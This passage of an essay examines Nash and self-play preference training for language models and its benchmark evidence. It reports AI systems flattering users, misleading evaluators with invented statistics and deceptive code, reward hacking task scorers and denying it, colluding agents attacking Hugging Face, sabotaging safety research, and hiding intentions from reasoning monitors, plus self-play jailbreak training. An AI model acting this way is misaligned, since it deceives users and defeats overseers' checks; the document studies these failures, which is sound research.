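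Self-play could make a policy more flattering than training against a fixed opponent would, because the opponent changes along with the policy and the training signal stays strong for flattery, as it does for real improvements. If raters prefer each degree of flattery to the one below it 60% of the time, an answer one degree more flattering than the policy's current answers will always win 60% of comparisons with them. This pressure would last until raters found the praise excessive, as they presumably would at some point. This is a prediction, not an experimental result.

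The pooled result of 60% may also combine raters who know better with raters who don't. Suppose 20% of raters check the figures and always choose the correct answer, while the other 80% skim and choose flattery three times out of four. Flattery again wins 60% of comparisons. If the developer counted only the careful raters, RLHF and NLHF would both train the model to give the correct answer. But a preference model that predicts a random rater's choice doesn't distinguish careful raters from the rest.

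### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, because its answers had become noticeably more sycophantic. They flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's system prompt late on 27 April to limit the harm, and began a full withdrawal on 28 April.

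OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory. OpenAI initially judged that these changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy because they can favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback and called the resulting answers "overly supportive but disingenuous".

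Before the update's release, the standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

The episode does not test NLHF, because a thumbs-up rates one answer by itself and OpenAI does not describe any training towards a Nash policy. Several things changed at once, so the published account does not establish how much the ratings contributed. However, the user trial resembled the Nash criterion. OpenAI uses such trials to see how users respond to a candidate model, including their preferences in side-by-side comparisons. A model can do well on this kind of test even when its developer should not release it.

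OpenAI's remedies also concern what it measures. The company said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, allow behavioural problems to block a launch even when user trials look good, and give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. A developer using a preference game would need the same remedies, because the game contains no information about which popular answers are harmful.

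### Raters persuaded by wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied people who were paid to find errors, whereas ChatGPT's users had no particular duty to look for them. In one task, a language model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other task, a model wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem, and 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

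The researchers trained the models with three rewards. For the reading task, one reward model imitated earlier human judgements of similar arguments, and a more general one was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, the reward depended on whether the program passed the two simplest tests, which approximated how the students checked programs. The table compares the evaluators' judgements before and after RLHF. The last column covers only problems that both versions of the model got wrong.

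| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more of the trained models' outputs, although these were hardly more often correct. The models supported wrong answers with invented statistics, selective quotations and more consistent arguments. Their faulty programs were harder to read and tended to pass the few tests that evaluators wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluators' tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but often failed the first test an evaluator tried.

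When Wen and colleagues trained the model on true correctness instead, it was correct more often and its wrong outputs misled people far less often. This supports their view that the imperfect reward caused the problem, although the size of the effect is now in doubt.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reading experiments gave the models too little information. The reward models saw the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but never the passage. The language model saw such a short excerpt that the answer could not have come from the text in roughly 87% of cases. Training could therefore hardly reward correctness and could only make the arguments more plausible. In the programming experiments, the setup cut short around a third of the problem descriptions.

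Chandna and colleagues then reran the setting with the general reward, using a newer model, step-by-step reasoning and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they kept the other changes but went back to missing and shortened passages, accuracy remained close to chance, so most of the improvement came from the passages. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators or rerun the other two settings. They report that the original researchers replied that the limited information was intentional, because human evaluation often has the same limits.

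The critics accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and they say this has already happened in products that optimize user feedback. But they doubt that the original experiment shows how often ordinary RLHF on paid raters' judgements has this effect. The human results still show that people with the passage in front of them accept many well-argued wrong answers.

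A pairwise judge without the passage would have had the same trouble as the reward model. It could compare how convincing two arguments sounded but not determine which was true, so the Nash policy would favour the one that sounded more convincing. In the rerun, giving the judge and the model the passage fixed much of the problem without changing RLHF's objective. This suggests that developers should check what information their judges have before changing how they combine the judges' verdicts.

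### Exploits of task scorers

Developers increasingly train and test models on automatically scored tasks, such as writing programs that must pass tests. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organization METR, described models from several developers that exploited bugs in scoring code or interfered with the task setup. METR observed that the models disavowed such strategies when asked about them, so they did not seem to misunderstand what users wanted. *EvilGenie* (2025), a programming benchmark by Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, also found explicit reward hacking by OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

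Asking a model not to cheat does not reliably stop it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a METR test in which a model hacked its reward in 80% of attempts. The rate rose to 95% when the model was asked to use only methods the task's designer had probably intended, and fell only to 70% when it was asked not to reward hack.

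More recent cases are more elaborate. Rogero reports that the software company Cursor used a model to audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on a coding benchmark. The auditing model classified 63% of the successful solutions as known answers that Claude had retrieved instead of working out. Evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often is mixed across benchmarks.

The most serious published case is the July 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that many agents, often assigned impossible tasks by mistake, were working together to get a passing score from an automated scorer, and that the attack grew out of this effort.

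NLHF and self-play preference optimization do not address this kind of failure. They combine comparisons that may conflict, whereas a task scorer gives each attempt a single number, so there are no raters' judgments to combine, no cycles to resolve and no Bradley-Terry model that could fit badly.

A developer could still turn the scores into a game by letting the higher score win each comparison and splitting ties. Suppose an honest attempt passes the tests 30% of the time and an exploit always passes. The exploit wins the 70% of comparisons where the honest attempt fails and half of the remaining ties, for a total of 85%. It is the Condorcet winner, so the Nash policy without a penalty always uses it. If the task is impossible, the exploit wins every comparison.

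Comparisons would help if the judge looked at how the model obtained its score and preferred an honest failure to a dishonest pass. Such a judge may be feasible, since *EvilGenie* found a language-model judge highly effective at detecting unambiguous reward hacking. But the gain would come from the judge's ability to spot the exploit, which a developer could also use to subtract a penalty from an ordinary reward. Both versions carry a risk that Rogero describes, citing 2025 work by Baker and colleagues. If training penalizes hacking that a monitor finds in a model's written reasoning, the model may learn to hide its intentions there and keep hacking.

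Preference training may only partly correct a model that has already learned to exploit scorers. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025) tested something close to this. According to Rogero, learning to reward hack sharply increased other unintended behaviour, including deception and sabotage of safety research. RLHF then removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

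The study did not include a Nash method, but the form of the NLHF objective gives no reason to expect a different result. Its payoff is averaged over the training prompts, so if those prompts are casual chats, two policies that differ only on complex tasks have the same payoff, and the equilibrium condition does not distinguish between them. A more successful remedy in Anthropic's study was to tell the model during training that exploiting the scorer was acceptable, so that doing so did not violate instructions. Anthropic's researchers recommend this as one safeguard among several, and later work has found gaps in it.

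### A game whose payoff is safety

Game theory can contribute more directly when the payoff is safe behaviour. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained one language model to play both an attacker, which writes prompts meant to get past a model's safeguards, and a defender, which answers them. Their method, Self-RedTeam, replaces the usual sequence in which developers collect attacks on a finished model and then train it to resist them.

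Each round starts with a harmful or harmless request. The attacker rewrites harmful requests to disguise their purpose and harmless ones to look suspicious. The defender answers, and a separate classifier, WildGuard, labels whether the prompt was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the defender refused. The defender earns reward for harmless answers, for refusing harmful prompts and for helping with harmless ones. Without the harmless requests, it could win by refusing everything. The attacker earns reward when the defender fails, and also for keeping the original intent of the request. Both roles reason in private before they write.

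The method has a theoretical guarantee for a simplified game in which each exchange earns the defender a reward $r$ between −1 and 1, and a plain refusal earns zero. At a Nash equilibrium, no prompt can push the defender's average reward below zero, and Liu, Jiang and colleagues count an answer with non-negative reward as safe. The defender can get zero by always refusing, so its average reward at equilibrium must be at least zero. If some prompt gave it a lower average than the equilibrium value, the attacker would switch to that prompt.

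For prompts that the attacker never uses at equilibrium, this argument limits only the average, so a defender that usually gave excellent answers and occasionally a harmful one could still satisfy it. The rewards used in training also differ from those in the simplified game. If the rewards for harmlessness and appropriate refusal have equal weight, a harmful answer to a harmless prompt scores zero, because the loss on harmlessness cancels the gain on appropriate refusal. The theorem also concerns the equilibrium, which Liu, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge is hard to reach exactly.

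The experiments used five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For the largest, Qwen2.5-14B, the table compares self-play with training the defender on a fixed set of attacks. Both trained versions were also trained on the starting model's answers to ordinary prompts, to preserve conversational quality.

| | Starting model | Fixed attacks | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, WildGuardTest | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
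| Successful attacks, WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| Successful attacks, DAN | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts answered | 95.6% | 96.9% | 96.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 36.9% | 35.5% | 38.1% |

Self-play clearly did better on two of the three sets of attacks, with little increase in unnecessary refusals. Training the attacker against a changing defender probably helped by making its attacks more varied. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86.3% of its prompts, whereas the self-play attacker used no tactic in more than 30%. The results were less favourable for Llama-3.1-8B, whose AlpacaEval win rate fell from 24.7% to 21.4% although its safety improved.

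The models remained far from meeting the guarantee. X-Teaming, an automated method that plans attacks over several turns of conversation, succeeded 66% of the time against the 14-billion-parameter model after training, down from 76% before. These attacks succeeded 62% and 80% of the time against the smaller Qwen models. This may be partly because Self-RedTeam trains on single prompts.

Since WildGuard supplied the reward, the model might also have learned to satisfy WildGuard without becoming safer. The researchers checked this by training with a different classifier, Qwen3Guard, and still found improvements on tests that WildGuard scored. Other models judged the attacks from X-Teaming and two other automated methods, and those success rates also fell. This is better evidence against judge-specific reward hacking than the language-model experiments on NLHF usually provide, although different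 classifiers may make some of the same errors.

Self-RedTeam and NLHF both use zero-sum games and self-play. A preference game like NLHF's tests the policy against other policies on fixed prompts that the developer collected, and the opponent looks for answers that raters like better. In Self-RedTeam, the opponent instead looks for prompts on which the model behaves badly, and it can find ones the developer never thought of. Self-RedTeam is self-play only in the sense that one network plays both roles. Because those roles differ, the game lacks the symmetry that lets a preference game guarantee a win rate of one half.

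Other groups have developed similar methods. Liu, Jiang and colleagues name AdvGame and WaltzRL as concurrent work, and Cai and colleagues describe several that train separate attackers and defenders or alternate the roles within one model. They warn that many of these methods are expensive, sensitive to training details, and dependent on assumptions that real systems may not meet.

A safety game can also miss the failure that a preference game rewards. The flattering answer about the business plan could earn the full reward in Self-RedTeam because it responds to a harmless request, does not refuse, and contains nothing that a classifier for dangerous content would normally flag. A game could target flattery by having the attacker write questions that express a false belief and rewarding the defender for correct answers. The developer would then need questions with reliable answers, and raters'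 preferences cannot establish which answers are correct.

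## What the benchmark gains show

Most of the published evidence that Nash methods improve language models comes from three benchmarks: AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. Each has a fixed set of prompts and a scoring rule, and all three use a version of GPT-4 to judge the answers. Wu and colleagues accept human evaluation as the standard for quality, but they used GPT-4 because human studies are hard to scale and repeat.

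### How the benchmarks keep score

AlpacaEval 2.0 contains 805 prompts, mostly general requests. For each one, the judge compares the tested model's answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo and estimates the probability that people would prefer the tested model's answer. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so a model that the judge rates as highly as GPT-4 Turbo scores 50%.

Arena-Hard has 500 harder prompts, mostly technical problems, and compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4-0314, an older version of GPT-4. MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up. GPT-4 explains its assessment of each answer, then grades it from 1 to 10 without seeing another model's answer. Rosset and colleagues point out that MT-Bench doesn't define how a 7 differs from a 5.

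Automatic judges tend to favour long answers. In 2024, Dubois and colleagues introduced a length-controlled version of the AlpacaEval win rate to correct for this. They fit a logistic model to the judge's verdicts, with separate terms for the tested model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the prompt. Setting the length term to zero estimates how often the model would win if both answers were equally long. According to Rosset and colleagues, the correction raises AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98. The correction doesn't remove a judge's bias towards other features, such as headings or a confident tone. Researchers have also found that answers with no relevant content can score highly with automatic judges.

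AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard suit Nash methods because the training objective and the benchmark score are both win rates according to a judge. However, these benchmarks use a fixed opponent, while the Nash guarantee covers every opponent. In the earlier A/B/C example, if the benchmark's stored answer is C, a policy that always gives B scores 80%, while the Nash policy scores only 50%.

A high win rate against a fixed opponent can't show that a model handles cyclic preferences well, because that win rate acts as a reward. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2026) make the related point in *COMAL* that Arena-Hard's single fixed opponent does not fully match their method's objective.

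### Which training judges could express a cycle

The table lists AlpacaEval 2.0 results for five methods, before and after training. The fourth column shows whether the training judge's preferences could have formed a cycle among answers to one prompt. If they couldn't, the judge rates at least one answer as good as or better than every other, so a developer doesn't need an equilibrium to define the best policy.

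| Method and starting model | Training judge | Rounds | Cycle possible? | Win rate | Answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNO, Orca-2.5 7B | GPT-4 Turbo, scores out of 6 | 3 | No | 10.8% to 22.6% | 1,174 to 2,228 |
| DNO, ten times the prompts | GPT-4 Turbo, scores out of 6 | 6 | No | 10.8% to 33.1% | 1,174 to 2,683 |
| SPPO, Mistral-7B | PairRM | 3 | Yes | 17.1% to 28.5% | 1,676 to 2,163 |
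| SPPO, Llama-3-8B | PairRM | 3 | Yes | 22.9% to 38.8% | 1,899 to 2,066 |
| INPO, Llama-3-8B | Reward model | 3 | No | 16.0% to 37.6% | – |
| INPO, Llama-3-8B | Preference model | 3 | Yes | 16.0% to 42.6% | – |
| COMAL, Llama-3-8B | Mixture of two reward models | 18 | No | 25.0% to 53.5% | – |
| COMAL, Qwen2.5-7B | Mixture of two reward models | 18 | No | 14.7% to 42.2% | – |
| S-SPPO, Llama-3-8B, evaluation judge as for SPPO | PairRM | 3 | Yes | 22.9% to 41.0% | 1,899 to 2,287 |
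| S-SPPO, Llama-3-8B, second evaluation judge | PairRM | 3 | Yes | 28.3% to 47.5% | 1,975 to 2,287 |

A version of GPT-4 judged the answers in every row. The win rates are length-controlled, except possibly those for COMAL, where the type is not specified. A dash means the main results do not include answer length. The rows are not a ranking of methods, because the INPO runs started from a Llama-3 model with only supervised fine-tuning, while SPPO, S-SPPO and COMAL started from Meta's finished Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

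DNO's training pairs came from numerical scores, which rule out cyclic preferences. Its practical version amounts to iterative DPO, and Rosset and colleagues suggest that a carefully designed version could approach the Nash equilibrium of general preferences. Their experiments can't test this, because maximizing GPT-4 Turbo's scores would have given the same solution.

COMAL's judge was an equal mixture of two Bradley-Terry reward models, meant to represent annotators with different tastes. If $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the leads that the two models give answer $y$ over answer $y'$, then

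$$P(y \succ y') = \tfrac12\,\sigma(d_1) + \tfrac12\,\sigma(d_2).$$

A single Bradley-Terry model cannot reproduce such a mixture in general, as Liu and colleagues note. But $y$ wins more than half the time exactly when $\sigma(d_1) > 1 - \sigma(d_2) = \sigma(-d_2)$, which means $d_1 + d_2 > 0$. The answer with the highest total score from the two models therefore beats every other answer, apart from ties. Without a penalty, the Nash policy always gives that answer, as does a policy that maximizes the sum of the two rewards.

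Liu and colleagues tested a preference cycle in a small problem with three options, majorities of 90%, 90% and 80%, and no language model. The tests with language models involved no cycles. In the small problem, iterative DPO, iterative IPO and SPPO all circled away from the equilibrium. INPO settled at the equilibrium of the regularized game, and only COMAL reached the equilibrium of the game without the regularization penalty.

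*Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* tested one version with an ordinary reward model and another with a preference model. The preference model can express cyclic preferences, but the way the researchers selected training pairs filtered some of them out. For each prompt, eight answers entered a knockout tournament. After the first round, winners played winners and losers played losers until one overall winner and one overall loser remained. The researchers then compared these two and kept the pair only if the overall winner won.

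The overall winner can fail to beat the overall loser in the final check only if the verdicts include a tie or a cycle. The loser lost its first comparison to some answer, and the winner either is that answer, beat it, or beat another answer that had beaten it. The procedure needs only 11 comparisons for eight answers, but the model gets no training on a prompt when the check reveals a cycle.

The remaining methods, SPPO and S-SPPO, use PairRM as the judge, which can produce cyclic preferences, and their training doesn't remove cycles in this way. Their results would be relevant to preference cycles if PairRM's comparisons of a model's five sampled answers often formed cycles that left no answer unbeaten. Neither team reports how often this happened.

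### Longer answers and different judges

Some published gains look larger than they are because they compare a raw win rate before training with a length-controlled one afterward. Rosset and colleagues describe DNO's improvement as a rise from 7% to 33%, but the starting model's length-controlled score was 10.8%. Chen and colleagues give S-SPPO's length-controlled gain on Mistral-7B as 14.7% to 30.8%, but the length-controlled starting score was 17.1%. The corrected gains are still large.

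S-SPPO's most prominent result is a raw win rate of 52.2% for an 8-billion-parameter model against GPT-4 Turbo. Length control reduces it to 47.5%. Under the judge that Wu and colleagues used for SPPO, the raw score is 46.5% and the length-controlled score is 41.0%. The average answer length is identical under both judges, so both apparently scored the same answers, and the change of judge therefore raised the length-controlled score by 6.5 points. S-SPPO's lead over SPPO is only 2.2 points under the first judge and 2.7 under the second.

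Length also accounts for much of S-SPPO's apparent advantage. Its answers on Llama-3 averaged 2,287 characters, while SPPO's averaged 2,066. Under the first judge, S-SPPO leads by 6.7 points in raw win rate, but by only 2.2 points after controlling for length.

In the SPPO experiments, PairRM rated the final iterative IPO model above the final SPPO model, but GPT-4, after length control, scored the IPO model at 20.1% and the SPPO model at 28.5%. The IPO answers averaged 2,760 characters and the SPPO answers 2,163, and Wu and colleagues believe that IPO had exploited PairRM's bias towards long answers. This is plausible, but PairRM's preferences also defined the game that SPPO was trained on. Because the final SPPO model lost to the IPO model under PairRM, it was not at the equilibrium of that game on those prompts, so reaching the equilibrium cannot explain its better GPT-4 score.

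GPT-4 Turbo judged answers in both DNO's training and its evaluation, and also wrote the model answers used in training and the benchmark's reference answers. Its judgments still depended on how the researchers asked for them. When it scored answers for the third round of training, it gave the student model an average of 5.25 out of 6 and its own answers 4.59. In AlpacaEval's direct comparisons, it preferred its own answers to the finished model's about 75% of the time. The prompts were different, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. But the student may have learned to satisfy the scoring instructions more than to write answers that GPT-4 Turbo prefers in direct comparisons.

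The benchmarks also give conflicting results. With ten times as many prompts and six rounds of training, DNO tripled its length-controlled AlpacaEval score, but its MT-Bench grade rose only from 6.88 to 6.97. INPO's best 8-billion-parameter model scored higher than Claude 3 Opus on AlpacaEval (42.6% vs. 40.5%) but much lower on Arena-Hard (37.8% vs. 60.4%). The INPO model had learned to do well on the type of request and comparison that AlpacaEval uses, but it probably hadn't overtaken one of the strongest commercial models of 2024 in general ability.

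These scores are also dated. Chen and colleagues' 2026 results still come from Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, with GPT-4 Turbo as the opponent. They are useful for comparing S-SPPO with SPPO, but provide little evidence of how such models compare with current ones.

### Holding the judge and the data fixed

A rise from 17% to 28% could come from the loss function, the judge, the fresh answers in each round or more training. To isolate the effect of the loss function, researchers need to train models that differ only in the loss, using the same starting point, judge and prompts. Several of the papers include comparisons close to this.

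| Comparison | Training judge | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO minus iterative DPO, own version | PairRM | +6.2 | – |
| SPPO minus iterative DPO, Snorkel's version | PairRM | +2.1 | +2.6 |
| SPPO minus iterative IPO | PairRM | +8.5 | – |
| INPO minus iterative DPO | Reward model | +9.3 | +10.5 |
| INPO minus iterative DPO | Preference model | +14.1 | +8.2 |
| INPO minus SPPO | Preference model | +9.8 | +8.6 |
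| COMAL minus iterative IPO, Llama-3 | Mixture of two reward models | +2.9 | −2.5 |
| COMAL minus iterative IPO, Qwen2.5 | Mixture of two reward models | −0.7 | −1.5 |

The published score tables give no error bars. If each prompt counts as one independent win or loss, the 95% margin of error for a difference between two models is roughly four to five points on AlpacaEval and five to six on Arena-Hard. The margin due to the choice of prompts is probably smaller, because both models answer the same ones. But these figures don't include chance differences between training runs, which nobody can estimate from a single run of each method.

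SPPO's lead over DPO depends on which DPO model it is compared with. The one Wu and colleagues trained finished at 22.3%. Snorkel, an AI company, had already released a model trained with three rounds of DPO from the same starting model, with the same judge and the same division of prompts. It scored 26.4%, 2.1 points below SPPO. The gap between the two DPO models was therefore larger than the gap between SPPO and Snorkel's model. On MT-Bench, SPPO scored 7.59 and Snorkel's model 7.58.

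After the first round, SPPO led Wu and colleagues' versions of DPO and IPO by only about one point. The gap widened because SPPO improved in every round, while IPO declined after the first and DPO after the second. The results therefore support the claim that SPPO's loss stays stable over three rounds more strongly than the claim that it makes better use of each comparison.

INPO has a larger lead over iterative DPO, well beyond the rough margin of error. Most of it appears even when the judge is a reward model, which cannot represent cyclic preferences. With that judge, INPO leads by 9.3 points on AlpacaEval. Switching to the preference model, which can represent cycles, widens the lead to 14.1 points on AlpacaEval but narrows it from 10.5 to 8.2 on Arena-Hard. Both changes could be noise, so they don't show whether the game-theoretic method benefits more from such a judge.

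*Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* attributes the better results with the preference model partly to dropping the Bradley-Terry assumption. But the preference model is also more accurate than the reward model on RewardBench, a benchmark for such models, which could also explain some of the gain. A cleaner experiment would fit a Bradley-Terry reward model to the preference model's judgments, then train one policy with each model. Any remaining difference between the policies would come from the part of those judgments that a single score can't represent.

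INPO's lead could also come from how its loss function differs from DPO's and how each method keeps the policy near a reference. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and rejected answers grows, so training always puts some pressure on the gap to widen. INPO's squared loss sets a finite target for the gap, which may prevent overfitting whether or not the preferences contain cycles. That target depends on both the previous policy and the original model, and their relative weight affects how far the policy can move.

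The regularized game seems to matter less. When the researchers removed INPO's penalty for moving away from the original model, its AlpacaEval score with the preference model fell only from 42.6% to 41.6%. Without the penalty, INPO is essentially iterative IPO, so in this experiment iterative IPO beat iterative DPO by about 13 points. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, it scored about two points lower than iterative DPO. Either the rest of the setup determines which loss does better, or some of the baselines were poorly tuned.

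The INPO experiments also compare two methods that aim at an equilibrium, INPO and SPPO. On AlpacaEval, INPO scored 9.8 points higher than SPPO, while SPPO scored only 4.3 points higher than iterative DPO. On Arena-Hard, SPPO scored 29.2% and iterative DPO 29.6%. If the equilibrium objective were the main cause of the gains, one would expect SPPO to do about as well as INPO and clearly better than iterative DPO.

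COMAL does much better under its training judge than under GPT-4. The training judge, a mixture of reward models, preferred COMAL's answers to iterative IPO's in 60.3% of comparisons on Llama-3 and 56.9% on Qwen2.5, both clearly above half. GPT-4 scored iterative IPO higher in three of the four comparisons in the table, though none of those differences exceeds the rough margin of error. COMAL may have learned the training judge's preferences better without producing answers that GPT-4 scores higher.

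The Llama-3 comparison also varies the number of rounds and the penalty strength along with the method. Iterative IPO and INPO deteriorated sharply in the seventh round, so Liu and colleagues used the best earlier version of each. COMAL ran for 18 rounds, with a much stronger penalty after the sixth. Liu and colleagues tried the stronger penalty on the other methods, but from the first round instead of after the sixth. On Qwen2.5, every method used the same penalty strength throughout, so the 56.9% result is the better evidence that updating the reference policy helps under the training judge.

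Other parts of these experiments produced gains as large as those from changing the loss. On Qwen2.5, IPO scored 33.4% on AlpacaEval after a single round of training and iterative IPO scored 42.9%, though the iterative version also involved more training. Before any SPPO training, using PairRM to choose the best of 16 answers raised Mistral-7B's score from 17.1% to 22.5%, almost half of SPPO's total gain.

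The DNO experiments also show how much the training data matter. More training to imitate good answers raised the starting model's length-controlled score from 10.8% to 11.6%, while DPO on a fixed set of comparisons raised it to 19.5%. Three rounds with fresh answers raised it to 22.6%. Rosset and colleagues got part of this gain by including pairs in which the judge preferred the student's answer to GPT-4 Turbo's. When they left out both those pairs and pairs of two student answers, the score was 21.6%.

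Precise estimates of the win rate against the current policy, which SPPO's theory relies on, seem to have contributed little to the final score. Wu and colleagues normally estimated this win rate by comparing each answer with all five samples. When they used only the selected winner and loser, the final length-controlled score was 28.3% instead of 28.5%. The extra comparisons may still be useful, because PairRM compared all five answers to select that pair.

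### Reasoning, truthfulness and safety

Training on preferences can damage skills that the judge doesn't test, so the DNO, SPPO, INPO and COMAL papers include tests with known answers. GSM8K contains school-level math problems, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The table gives scores before and after training.

| Method and starting model | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
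| DNO, Orca-2.5 7B | 63.5 to 54.2 | 48.9 to 60.6 |
| SPPO, Mistral-7B | 41.9 to 42.7 | 66.9 to 70.0 |
| SPPO, Llama-3-8B | 75.9 to 74.9 | 51.7 to 58.0 |
| INPO, Llama-3-8B | 73.4 to 80.8 | 53.4 to 64.9 |
| COMAL, Llama-3-8B | 77.0 to 77.5 | – |
| COMAL, Qwen2.5-7B | 77.5 to 91.0 | – |

The clearest harm is to DNO's mathematical ability. Its GSM8K score fell by more than nine points, but its average over six tests still rose from 65.2 to 67.5 because its scores on tests of other skills improved.

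On Mistral-7B, SPPO's final GSM8K score was slightly above the starting model's, while iterative DPO fell to 32.3 and iterative IPO to 37.5. SPPO had no such advantage in the INPO experiments, where iterative DPO, SPPO and INPO all finished between 80.8 and 81.3. Results also depend on how researchers run the test. Wu and colleagues found that SPPO slightly lowered Llama-3's GSM8K score, but Chen and colleagues found a rise from 76.4 to 78.2 when they tested the released model under strict answer matching.

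COMAL's results on Llama-3 suggest that iterative training can limit the loss of programming and reasoning skills. The starting model scored 79.2 on HumanEval, a programming test. Its score fell to 65.6 after a single round of DPO, but only to 77.2 after COMAL and 77.7 after iterative IPO. On BigBench Hard, a reasoning test, the score fell from 66.4 to 51.0 after single-round DPO, 63.3 after COMAL and 62.6 after iterative IPO. Since iterative IPO did about as well as COMAL on both tests, COMAL's reference updates don't explain the smaller losses.

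The TruthfulQA gains are encouraging, but they aren't specific to Nash methods. In the INPO experiments, iterative DPO raised the score from 53.4 to 60.7, and INPO raised it to 64.9. On Mistral-7B, Snorkel's DPO model scored 70.9, slightly above SPPO. A better TruthfulQA score also doesn't mean that a model will tell a user that the figures in a business plan are wrong, because a model can answer a question about a common myth accurately without disappointing anyone.

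None of the five papers reports benchmark results for harmful requests, attacks on safeguards or sycophancy. Chen and colleagues use the term "safety mechanism" for S-SPPO's ability to weaken a training signal without reversing it, which they test on GSM8K. Earlier work on other preference games did include safety tests, so the gap reflects what these teams chose to study rather than a technical obstacle.

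### From research models to products

No developer appears to have documented training a widely used assistant towards a Nash policy. Wu and colleagues have released their SPPO models, and TRL, an open-source library for training language models, includes a trainer for Nash-MD. These releases make the methods easy to try, but they aren't evidence that any product uses them. Developers often describe their training only in outline, so some may use a preference game without saying so. They may also use components of these methods, such as fresh comparisons in each round, without seeking an equilibrium.

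Supporters can reply that a method can be shown to work before it is turned into a finished product. The university groups behind SPPO and COMAL worked with models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and a few graphics processors, and benchmarks let such groups compare their methods. Helpfulness as people judge it is also part of alignment, since a model that ignores a request or answers it confusingly serves its user badly even if it causes no harm. AlpacaEval's scores correlate with people's votes, which suggests that the benchmark partly measures this helpfulness.

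SPPO offers the best support for this defence. PairRM supplied the training comparisons, but GPT-4, a different and much larger model, rated the trained model's answers clearly better. Wu and colleagues' models must therefore have learned something more general than PairRM's preferences. The same defence applies, however, to Snorkel's DPO model, which was also trained on PairRM's comparisons and which GPT-4 also rated clearly better. A proof of concept for the Nash objective itself would need prompts on which the judge's preferences form large cycles, and a test against models trained to beat the finished model.
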